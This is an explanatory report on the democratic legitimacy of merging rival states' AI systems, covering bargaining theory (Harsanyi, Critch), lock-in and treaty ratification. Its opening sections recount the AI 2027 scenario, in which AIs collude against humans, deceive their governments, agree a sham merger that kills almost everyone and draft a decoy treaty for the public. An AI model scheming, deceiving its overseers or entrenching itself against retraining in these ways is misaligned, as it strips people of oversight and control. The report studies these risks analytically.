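# Democratic legitimacy of governments merging AI systems on behalf of their citizens

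## What an AI merger is and why consent to it is in question

An AI merger is an agreement by which two or more parties replace their separate AI systems with a single system that pursues a compromise of their goals. The parties might be rival states, rival firms or a mix of the two. Writers on advanced AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008, mostly as a way for powerful rivals to avoid a war or a reckless race. No AI merger has happened, and diplomacy is far from producing one. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, advised against expecting even a treaty from planned talks on AI between the United States and China.

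Governments and company executives would negotiate the merger, the merged system could hold great power over everyone else, and the arrangement might be very hard to undo. A few people's idea of a fair compromise could then bind whole populations and their descendants. It is unclear whether those populations could meaningfully consent, for instance through a referendum or a citizens' assembly. The members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery to resemble the population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

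### The 2029 deal in *AI 2027*

The clearest worked-out case is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes how AI might develop over the following years and has two alternative endings, both offered as forecasts and not as recommendations. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its invented Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the "race" ending, neither side slows down. By 2028, AI systems more capable than any person advise both countries' governments and armed forces. Each AI persuades its own side that the other is building terrifying weapons, and a huge arms buildup follows.

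In 2029, after much AI-assisted debate, the two governments agree to stop. Under the main term of the agreement, which the AIs proposed, each country will replace its own AI with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1, instructed to want the flourishing of America, of China and of everyone else. Under international monitoring, both countries swap their old chips for new ones that run Consensus-1. The deal is a sham, because both AIs had goals their makers never intended and had already agreed to support each other against the humans. Consensus-1 is a compromise between those goals, and it kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

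The AIs in this story betray both governments. But before the betrayal came to light, the governments had already done something questionable by handing enormous power to a new system without asking their citizens. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no vote on Consensus-1, in a legislature or anywhere else. Even if the AIs had been honest, Consensus-1 would have carried out a bargain that nobody outside the negotiations had approved.

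The "slowdown" ending comes close to showing that, at least on the American side. OpenBrain pauses, rebuilds, and ends up with Safer-4, an AI loyal to the Americans in charge of it. They are an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. In July 2028 Safer-4 privately agrees a deal over the resources of space with the Chinese AI, which is loyal to nobody in China. The two AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public, and a system again called Consensus-1 will enforce both agreements. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, but the public hears only about the decoy and is delighted. At town halls, people ask the Vice President, who is running for President, who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. When his opponent calls for Congress to have control,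 he answers that Congress would be too slow. Most people let the matter drop, and he wins easily.

The committee had come near the underlying question a few months earlier. With an AI's help, its members wondered whether they could rewrite the document that sets the AI's goals so that it balanced everyone's interests equally. That could have meant balancing the interests of all humans, or just Americans, or making a weighted compromise between different views, with each committee member's view counting the same. The members mostly avoided deciding whose interests to include because they had more pressing things to think about. The negotiators of a real merger could avoid deciding too, but the system they built would still contain an answer, because any compromise is between particular parties.

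The rest of this report assumes that a merged system does exactly what the negotiators agreed, which is a large assumption. Kokotajlo and colleagues call such a system impossible to build today, though they expect it to become easy once researchers know how to give a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans in every field) the goals they intend. They reason that an AI that can follow a company's specification can also follow a treaty. Consent is worth arguing about mainly if this is true, because if nobody can steer the system, it makes little difference whose wishes the negotiators wrote down.

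### Trading, merging and the costs that remain

The argument for merging goes back to a short mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), about two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they save some of those expenses but add to what economists call agency costs. The owners of the larger company depend on managers who have their own interests, so for as long as the company exists, the owners must monitor those managers and absorb the losses when monitoring fails.

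Two AIs face the same choice, and Dai thought merging would suit them much better. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which score every outcome by how much each AI wants it. (Strictly, Dai's AIs also average their beliefs about the world.) They would then transfer all their information and physical assets to the new AI. Each original AI needs to check only once, during construction, that the new one will pursue the agreed average. Dai judged this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. After the check, no further supervision is needed, so the perpetual agency costs disappear. If that is right, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

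Dai's AIs act for themselves. If each AI instead acts for a government, and each government for its public, merging solves only part of the problem. The parties can check during construction that the new system matches the formula in the agreement, but inspecting its code cannot show whether the formula matches what citizens want. If a government has misread its citizens or never consulted them, the new system will carry out that mistake precisely.

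Removing the need for supervision may even make matters worse for citizens. Owners who supervise their managers year after year also discover that some of their own instructions were poor, and correct them. Elections let voters do something similar. A system that needs no supervision once it is built takes away this chance to find and correct bad instructions. However, a government could publish a merged system's goals and let outsiders verify them, which is impossible with a minister's private goals. The government would have to choose to do so, and the White House in the slowdown ending chooses the opposite.

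Dai left open how the parties would set the weights. The usual answer is the "values handshake". The entry on it at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, quotes an essay by Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander imagines an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien AI that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both can predict that the Earth AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Fighting would waste resources, might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, and might provoke the loser into destroying everything. So both rewrite themselves into one AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander prefers this to dividing the universe in two because the merged AI can use each resource for whatever it suits best and presents a united front to outsiders.

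The 60 and the 40 are bargaining weights, the shares of influence that each party's goals receive in the merged system. Here they depend only on military strength. Suppose the 60 per cent belonged to a country of 50 million people and the 40 per cent to a country of 200 million. Each person in the smaller country would have six times the weight of a person in the larger one, and people in countries without a powerful AI would have none, unless one of the negotiating parties cared about them. Two AIs with no citizens may have no reason to object, but governments that claim to act for their people need some further justification for weights based on the odds of winning a war.

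### How a merger differs from a joint project or a restrictive treaty

Most serious proposals for states to cooperate on AI fall well short of a merger. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other founding members 15 per cent between them. A simple majority would decide most things, but changing the AI's fundamental goals would take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The leaders of every founding member would have access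 to switches that shut down the data centres. The treaty would be interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

Under those rules, the members share an AI and keep debating its goals, whereas in a merger they agree on the goals before building the system. The boundary is blurry because a merged system could in principle take instructions from a joint council, and a joint project could become permanent. The practical test is whether people can still vote to change the system's goals once it is running.

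A treaty that only restricts AI requires even less agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, for example, would have governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence. A country can give up a great deal by joining such a treaty, and its citizens may well want a say in it. But because the treaty only limits what can be built, governments don't have to agree on which goals a common system should pursue or how much each country's goals should count.

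### Lock-in and the standard of consent

Value lock-in occurs when one set of goals governs for so long, or so securely, that later people cannot change it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power might use AGI to bring this about. The power would train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal, give that AGI authority over police and military machines, and keep copies in several places so that no single accident or attack could destroy it. As later systems learned and changed, the power would reload the original AGI to check that they still held to the first goals. Two countries could do the same with a treaty, provided each could verify that all the military and law-enforcement AIs on both sides were bound by it.

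*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defined lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. Before the event, many different values might end up in power, and afterwards very few could. This definition covers rulers who could change course at any time but never will, whom a definition based on being unable to leave would miss. Forethought prefers it and accepts that it draws no sharp line between lock-in and other events with lasting effects. The reversibility of an AI merger is therefore a matter of degree, and an exit clause does little for citizens if nobody with the power to use it would ever want to.

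Time limits are weaker protection than they seem, because rulers who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a merged system had a ten-year term, it might be impossible for anyone to refuse a renewal by the end of it.

Governments' need to trust the deal also pushes them to make it permanent, which puts it beyond their citizens' control. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that an AI which humans can shut down or alter seems unable to merge with one that they cannot, or even with one that they can alter only in some different way. If one government can reprogram the merged system next year, the other has no guarantee that the deal will hold. A joint off switch that needs both governments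 might satisfy them both, but one controlled by a single country's voters would not. *AI 2027* describes an extreme case, Consensus-1, whose treaty duties override any future orders or retraining.

In ordinary politics, weak consent to a decision matters less because people can revisit it later. If a government signs something unpopular that it hardly mentioned in its campaign, voters can vote it out, a new parliament can repeal the law, and most treaties allow withdrawal. People who lost the argument, or were children at the time, get another chance to decide. Without those later chances, legitimacy depends entirely on the original decision. That decision has to be better informed than an ordinary vote, have wider agreement, and take account of people not yet born, who can never be asked.

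Permanence is not always bad. Forethought notes that the American founders made some liberal values last for over 250 years, which many people welcome. Refusal can also be irreversible. The fallback if voters or a parliament reject an agreement might be a war between countries with superhuman weapons, and demanding perfect consent could then do more harm than a flawed merger. This lowers the standard of consent that anyone can reasonably ask for in an emergency, but it also gives negotiators a motive to declare one, as the Vice President does when he calls Congress too slow.

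### From the citizen to the merged system

Political scientists describe representative government as a series of delegations, in which a person or group (the principal) relies on someone else (the agent) to act on its behalf. The principal-agent gap is the difference between what the agent does and what the principal would want done. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) traces four delegations in 17 West European countries: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants.

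An AI merger would lengthen this chain. Citizens elect a legislature, which chooses an executive or, where voters elect a president directly, at least keeps a check on one. The executive sends negotiators, the negotiators give the agreed goals to developers, and the developers build the merged system. Assuming that the engineering works means assuming only that the last step goes well. The earlier steps depend on people with careers, loyalties and secrets, and a loyal AI does not fix problems in those steps because it serves whoever gives it instructions. In *AI 2027*, American delegates at a summit receive an AI's advice through earpieces, but nobody represents voters in the same way in their relationship with the delegates.

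In *The scope of accountability of international organisations* (2025), Andonova observes that international organisations are already several steps away from the people who entrusted them with functions and resources, and that their legitimacy still depends on being accountable. Governments can at least withhold money from an international organisation. If the parties to a merger had handed over all their assets, as in Dai's version, they would have nothing left to withhold.

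The chain is shorter for firms and does not include citizens. Shareholders elect a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive directs the developers. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a privately built AGI would by default answer either to the chief executive or to the company's governing structure. Even in the second case, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. If none of that happened, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. This is part of Forethought's case for putting a coalition of democracies in charge instead. Forethought also expects a government to step in before a company got that far, probably in haste. Something similar happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the President shuts down the AGI projects of five American companies,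 sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain and gives their leaders a place in the new structure. Citizens are then part of the chain, but only through a President they elected for other reasons.

Ratification is the domestic step, through parliament, a vote or some other means, that makes a negotiated agreement binding on a state. It lets people near the start of the chain inspect what agents further down have done before the agreement takes effect, so its timing matters. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that replacing the chips would take several months. If one side backed out when the work was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as all of its rival's. Once most chips on both sides had been replaced, a state would have to win a civil war before it could break the treaty, so a referendum at that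 stage could only record an opinion.

Whether ratification makes a merger legitimate depends on which kind of legitimacy is meant. Normative legitimacy is the right to rule, or to take a binding decision for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler or a decision has that right. A decision can have one without the other. In the slowdown ending, the public welcomes the treaty and elects the Vice President, so perceived legitimacy is very high, but the voters have approved a document that their government knows to be a decoy. Conversely, a carefully informed and fairly counted vote can leave the losing side convinced that someone cheated them.

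### Evidence about an event that has not happened

Nobody can observe how citizens respond to an AI merger, so the evidence about consent is indirect, and each kind has different limits. Researchers can use formal bargaining models to show how the merged system's goals depend on who bargains, or when the need for ratification restrains a negotiator, but the conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions about what the parties want and know. Philosophical argument is needed to determine what valid consent would require and whether a government may give it for people abroad or not yet born, because no measurement can settle questions of normative legitimacy. Surveys can estimate how much the views of leaders, AI developers and the public differ today, but few respondents have thought about superintelligence for long, and their answers may change once the choice is real.

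Historical cases involve real decisions with real consequences, but they only partly resemble an AI merger. Treaty practice shows how far executives go in binding their countries when the law lets them. The European Union shows how countries have pooled authority across borders over decades, and past referendums on union and integration show how voters handle a large, complicated and lasting question. Most of these decisions could be reversed; Britain, for example, left the Union after 47 years of membership. Success in these cases is therefore weak evidence about an irreversible choice, but failure is stronger evidence, because a merger would be harder to understand and correct.

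Citizens' assemblies and public exercises in writing rules for AI can show whether ordinary people, given time and information, reach considered judgments on technical questions, though organisers have usually been free to ignore the results. Experiments are better at isolating causes. A researcher can present similar groups with the same decision, tell one group that it came from a referendum and another that it came from officials, and compare how willingly each accepts it. This measures perceived legitimacy, so a procedure that persuaded people to accept a bad merger would score as well as one that gave them good reason to accept a good one.

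## How the merged system's goals depend on who bargains

A formal model of bargaining starts from a list of parties and what each one wants. In models of an AI merger, the parties are usually two nations, and the modeller gives each nation a single set of wishes. The same mathematics works with other parties, such as the two populations, but the recommended system may then be very different.

### Utility functions and Harsanyi's weighted sum

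A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that a party prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility (the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose a government gives 10 to a secure peace, 6 to a tense standoff and 0 to a war. It would give up the standoff for a gamble between peace and war only if the chance of peace were above 60 per cent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such a function exists for anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions. The numbers have no natural unit or zero, so the government could multiply them all by seven, or add three to each, and they would still describe the same preferences.

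An agreement is Pareto optimal if no other available agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. This is a weak test. A system that served one party and ignored the other would pass it, because any change would make the favoured party worse off.

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, connected the two ideas. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give his aggregation theorem in its modern form. Suppose that every individual's preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so do the preferences of whoever decides for the group. Suppose also that the decider respects unanimity, which means being indifferent between two options when everyone else is, and preferring an option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes.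 Then the decider's utility W must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where all the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant that affects no choice. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers supplied sound ones. The result is also fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a decider who violates unanimity only slightly still ends up close to a weighted sum.

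Negotiators who want a merged system to handle risk consistently, and never to pass over an option that all the parties prefer, must therefore give it a utility function that is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Dai's 2008 proposal for merging AIs had this form. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which need not be equal, or whose utilities to include. The U's could belong to two governments, two populations or eight billion people, and the theorem applies equally to each.

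### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's gambles come with known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel. Rival governments would probably disagree about important odds, such as the chance that a new weapon will work. According to Mongin and Pivato, if two people have different utilities, act on their own probabilities and agree about at least one pair of options, a decider with one consistent set of beliefs and values can respect their unanimous preferences only if the two people's probabilities are identical.

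This is because the decider's evaluation multiplies one set of probabilities by one set of utilities, while the weighted sum adds the first person's probabilities times the first person's utilities to the same product for the second. The two can be equal for every option only if the people share their probabilities or their utilities, so that the common part factors out, or if one of them has no weight. More flexible models of belief do not remove the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows people to hold a range of probabilities, but a strong form of the unanimity condition still requires everyone to share one precise set of probabilities, unless one person dictates. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that utilities still combine as Harsanyi said, but that respecting everyone's preferences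 is harder than earlier work suggested.

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives an example in which two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each would try its own, since the expected utility is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of only 0.45. Trying one would have an expected utility of 1.35, so the merged AI would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

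Dai's other example shows that a weighted sum can fail even without disagreement about facts. One AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets the same for staples. They can't both succeed. A merged AI that adds their utilities will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed and, knowing this, the AI with the other goal won't join. Both might accept a fair coin toss, but an ordinary utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals better than groups.

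### Critch's rule for shifting weight

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, works out what a joint machine would have to do. He imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. Each has its own utility function and its own beliefs about how the world works and what the machine will observe. They must agree on a policy, meaning a plan for what the machine will do after every possible series of observations.

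Because the parties can always agree to choose between two policies at random before the machine starts, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Every point on the outer edge of this set maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. A Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises w₁ times the first party's expected utility plus w₂ times the second's, where each party calculates its expectation from its own beliefs on the day of signing.

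The other step follows the policy forward in time. Each party's expectation is an average over possible futures, and a future that a party thought unlikely counts for little in that party's average. Once a particular series of observations has occurred, the machine should act as though each party's original weight had been multiplied by the probability which that party gave to the series. The machine must therefore judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it must shift weight toward the party whose beliefs predicted its observations better. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, put the rule in one line: a party's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to what the machine observed. For two parties A and B:

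new weight of A = (old weight of A × A's probability) ÷ (old weight of A × A's probability + old weight of B × B's probability)

Suppose the parties start with equal weights and the machine observes an event to which A had given a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the same thing happens again, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, and the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. Small differences in foresight also add up. If A gives 0.6 and B gives 0.5 to each of twenty successive observations, A's weight rises from 0.5 to more than 0.97.

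This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. The machine behaves as if it were unsure which party's whole outlook was correct, and as if whoever was right about the facts were also right about what to value. Critch says this link between facts and values is a fiction that results from the algebra. If the parties share beliefs, their probabilities always match, so the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula. In Dai's example of the safe, if each AI cares only about what its own guess wins, a machine following the rule would judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, and would try both.

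Critch illustrates the rule with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will see a green one. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights on their utilities can match this, because it always splits the cake if the weights are roughly even and gives it all to the same person if they are lopsided, whatever the colour. The optimal policy is in effect a bet on the cake's colour, although neither Alice nor Bob cares what colour it is.

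A follow-up paper by Critch and Russell (2017), *Servant of Many Masters*, applies the result to contracts and treaties in general. When the signatories hold different beliefs, an agreement that aims for Pareto optimality tends to contain hidden bets. Critch and Russell think making these bets explicit could attract more parties to shared AI systems and so help avert an arms race, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

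Desai and colleagues tested that point in a small simulation. A software agent moves across a grid that represents a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a fifth of moves slip. In a world without slips, the agent set off toward goal 2 but turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second party would have given such a run a probability of about 0.17, and the first party a probability of 1. The payoff the second party would expect, estimated from 100 simulations at each position along the way, stayed high until the agent turned and then fell sharply. In a world with slips, the first move slipped. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero. Desai and colleagues note that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation.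 In an AI merger that nobody can leave, that party would have to accept the result.

### Governments' forecasts and citizens' influence

If each nation is one player, Critch's rule uses the government's probabilities. Suppose country A's intelligence service tells its leaders that a technical breakthrough is unlikely, while most independent experts and much of the public expect it. The leaders negotiate based on the intelligence service's forecast. If the breakthrough then happens, A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Even the citizens who expected it lose influence, and voting the officials out doesn't restore A's weight.

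A party with a low weight can regain influence if its later forecasts are better than its rival's, though the merged system may have made irreversible choices in the meantime. A weight of zero is permanent, because zero times any probability is still zero. If a government treats something as impossible and it happens, its people could permanently lose their influence over the system, even though that one mistake has no bearing on whether their interests deserve less attention.

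The rule can be defended on the grounds that both governments would have wanted it. Each signs because, by its own beliefs, it expects to gain, and in the cake example each side's expected utility is 7 units lower if they don't bet. But in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (2015) argues that a shared preference binds society only when people also share their reasons for it. Alice likes the bet because she expects red, and Bob because he expects green. The bet is better than an even split for Alice only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one third. At least one of them must therefore be mistaken, and their combined utility is 30 instead of the 40 they would get by sharing.

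This objection is especially strong for a merger, because two legislatures could both approve the same text enthusiastically while each expected its own country to win the hidden bets. Mongin also distinguishes preference from decision, since voters may elect a candidate unanimously even though some of them voted strategically against their real favourite. A unanimous vote for a merger would be a decision by the people, but it would not prove that they all preferred the merged system, let alone for the same reasons. Negotiators could avoid the problem by fixing the weights, but they would then have to reject terms that both governments believed were better.

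Critch's theorem also requires the parties to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Governments with secret intelligence don't meet this condition. Critch suggests that one party might trade some of its weight for the other's information. If a government did this, its citizens would permanently lose some influence in exchange for information they might never see.

### Two governments and two peoples

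Differences in goals within each country can matter even when everyone agrees about the facts. An invented example with simple numbers shows how. Two countries, A and B, are merging their AI systems, and the merged system will divide its resources among security, present welfare and reserves for the future. The bargaining weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each government has an ideal division, and so does each population:

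| | Security | Welfare | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Government B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Citizens of A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Citizens of B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In this example, everyone has logarithmic utility. Government A's is 0.6 × ln(security share) + 0.3 × ln(welfare share) + 0.1 × ln(reserves share), where ln is the natural logarithm. For any given goal, doubling its share always adds the same amount of utility, so each further unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Leaving any goal with nothing is unacceptable.

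The best compromise gives each end the weighted average of the parties' ideal shares. This average is the end's coefficient in the weighted sum. A little more spending on an end raises the sum at a rate equal to its coefficient divided by its current share. At the best division these rates are all equal, since otherwise moving resources from one end to another would raise the sum. The shares are therefore proportional to the coefficients. Since the shares and the coefficients each add up to one, they are equal. If the governments bargain, security gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64, welfare gets 0.26 and reserves get 0.10. If the two populations could bargain directly with the same weights, security would get 0.24, welfare 0.50 and reserves 0.26.

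The utilities are negative because the logarithm of a fraction is negative, and numbers closer to zero are better:

| | Utility under the governments' merger | Utility under the citizens' merger |
|---|---|---|
| Government A | −0.90 | −1.20 |
| Government B | −0.81 | −1.27 |
| Citizens of A | −1.45 | −1.04 |
| Citizens of B | −1.27 | −1.04 |

The governments' merger is Pareto optimal for the governments, meaning that no other division would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Yet both populations would be better off under the citizens' merger, which was also available. Because the utilities are logarithmic, these losses can be expressed in resources. Country A's citizens would be as well off under the citizens' merger with 34 per cent less of everything as they are under the governments' merger, and country B's with 20 per cent less. Each population loses very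 little by compromising with the other. If A's citizens could dictate the division, their utility would be −1.03 instead of −1.04, and the same is true of B's citizens.

Tougher bargaining between the governments would not help either. If the weights were reversed, so that B had 0.6 and A had 0.4, the share for security would move from 0.64 to 0.66. Even if one government got all of the weight, security would receive either 0.6 or 0.7, two or three times what the populations want. A's citizens might cheer each point of weight their government won, but the choice of whose preferences to enter under "A" would affect them most, and it would already have been made.

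Critch assumes that the problem of aligning a machine with a single human decision-making unit has been solved, then asks how a machine could serve several. Treating a nation as one such unit hides the principal-agent gap between a government and its citizens. The mathematics doesn't require this simplification, because Critch's results extend to any number of players. Treating governments as the players is realistic, since they would do the negotiating, but a policy that is "optimal for both nations" may not be optimal for both peoples.

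### What the example takes for granted

Giving "the citizens of A" one utility function is a simplification, because real populations disagree. Majority voting may not produce a consistent ranking of their priorities. Suppose a third of citizens rank security first, welfare second and reserves last; a third rank welfare, then reserves, then security; and a third rank reserves, then security, then welfare. Two thirds then prefer security to welfare, two thirds prefer welfare to reserves, and two thirds prefer reserves to security. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any voting rule over rankings that always produces a consistent result violates some other reasonable condition.

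If the citizens' shares in the example are averages that count every person equally, "worse for both peoples" does not mean worse for every person. A quarter of A's citizens could agree exactly with their government and the national average could still be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, provided the others wanted even less security. That quarter would be better off under the governments' merger than under the citizens' merger.

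Averages like these also depend on comparing utilities between people, which economists and philosophers have argued over for decades. Since the unit of each utility function is arbitrary, a weight means little until somebody fixes the units. If country A doubled all its utility numbers and kept its weight of 0.6, it would have the influence of a country with a weight of 0.75, although its preferences had not changed. Making each party's coefficients add up to one, as in the example, is a convention that does not measure how much anyone cares. Lionel Robbins influentially denied that such comparisons mean anything. Harsanyi (2008), in the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that people make them all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He admitted that people are likely to make errors when judging someone from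 a very different culture, and that some comparisons may be impossible, such as how much others enjoy an art form that leaves the observer cold. He thought few political decisions depended on such hard cases, but a merger between rival countries with different cultures might.

Even if people's utilities were in comparable units, their sum might not measure well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe attitudes to risk and may not measure well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, which would make the dispute largely about words. Most of these objections do not affect the central claim of the two-country example, because it compares each population's utility under one deal with the same population's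 utility under the other. The claim requires some way of combining the utilities of citizens within each country, but no comparison between A's citizens and B's.

The choice of logarithms matters less than the choice of ends. If utility rose in a straight line with each share, the governments' merger would put everything into security and the citizens' merger would put everything into welfare, and both populations would still prefer the citizens' merger. The bargaining weights had little effect because both countries want security, welfare and reserves. If the ends had been welfare in A and welfare in B, the weights would have decided almost everything, and each population might have been glad of a government that bargained hard for its share.

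Another assumption is that the parties are honest. Critch points out that a party may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal in order to win more weight, and may also misreport its beliefs. A government could also misreport what its citizens want, and the other side would have little reason to object if the false report made agreement easier.

Finally, the example assumes a large gap between governments and citizens. If each government's ideal were halfway between the one given above and its citizens' ideal, the governments' merger would leave A's citizens worse off by the equivalent of 12 per cent of resources instead of 34, and B's citizens by 3 per cent instead of 20. With no gap, it would leave neither group worse off. Only measurement can show how far real leaders differ from their publics, and in which direction.

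## What ratification can correct in theory

In the two-country example, the governments agreed on one division of the merged system's resources even though both peoples would have preferred a particular alternative. The obvious remedy is a ratification vote by each people or its parliament. Political scientists and economists have modelled such votes since the 1970s, mostly for treaties, budgets and bills. In these models, well-informed voters can block a deal that is worse than no deal, but they often cannot improve a poor deal that is still better than none.

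### Why negotiators depart from their citizens' wishes

Heads of government have their own reasons for negotiating. According to *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), they may hope to become more popular, to push through a policy that opponents at home would otherwise block, or to pursue their own idea of the national interest. These aims don't necessarily match what citizens want.

According to Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, citizens, parliaments and interest groups can threaten to veto an executive's policy or to punish the executive for it later. Both threats require some knowledge of what the executive did and what else it could have done. Negotiators learn this during the talks, including which terms the other side would have accepted, while outsiders must spend resources to find it out. A signed deal is also hard to reverse, because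 reopening the talks causes delay and may make the whole agreement collapse, and opponents rarely have an alternative text ready. An election is a clumsy way to object to one agreement, because voters might have to wait years and then vote against a government they otherwise support.

After an irreversible AI merger, the threat of punishment would be weaker still, and citizens would depend almost entirely on the veto.

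### Putnam's two-level game

Putnam pictures a leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the parties, agencies and interest groups whose approval the leader needs at home. A country's "win-set" is the set of all deals that would gain the necessary majority there in a simple yes-or-no vote. Negotiators can conclude only a deal that lies in both countries' win-sets. Since both countries must ratify the same text, an amendment by one counts as a rejection unless the other accepts it.

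A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that could be ratified at home, makes agreement less likely. But it can strengthen a negotiator abroad, because one who cannot get a concession approved at home has a good reason to refuse it. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. If the win-set becomes too small, no deal remains that both countries would ratify.

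A ratifier that is hard to satisfy helps citizens only if it holds out for what they want. In the two-country example, a strongly patriotic parliament might win country A's government more bargaining weight, but this would do little to lower security to the level A's citizens want.

Ratification also creates a way for agreements to fail. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot keep the promise because ratification failed at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. A merged system that neither side could alter would prevent voluntary defection once it was running. Involuntary defection would remain possible until then, and it would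 be most dangerous if one country voted no after both had begun replacing their chips.

Several deals may lie in the win-set (the deals voters would ratify), and the vote does not choose among them. Putnam imagines a country divided over two possible deals, X and Y. Of its voters, 45 per cent want X and would rather have no deal than Y. Another 45 per cent want Y and would rather have no deal than X. The remaining 10 per cent prefer Y but would accept X. Either deal would pass with 55 per cent, so the negotiator can choose which to bring home, even though Y would beat X by 55 to 45 in a direct contest.

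A negotiator can also refuse a deal that would win ratification at home. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept. President Woodrow Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing," and the United States never ratified the treaty.

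### The case that negotiation frees executives

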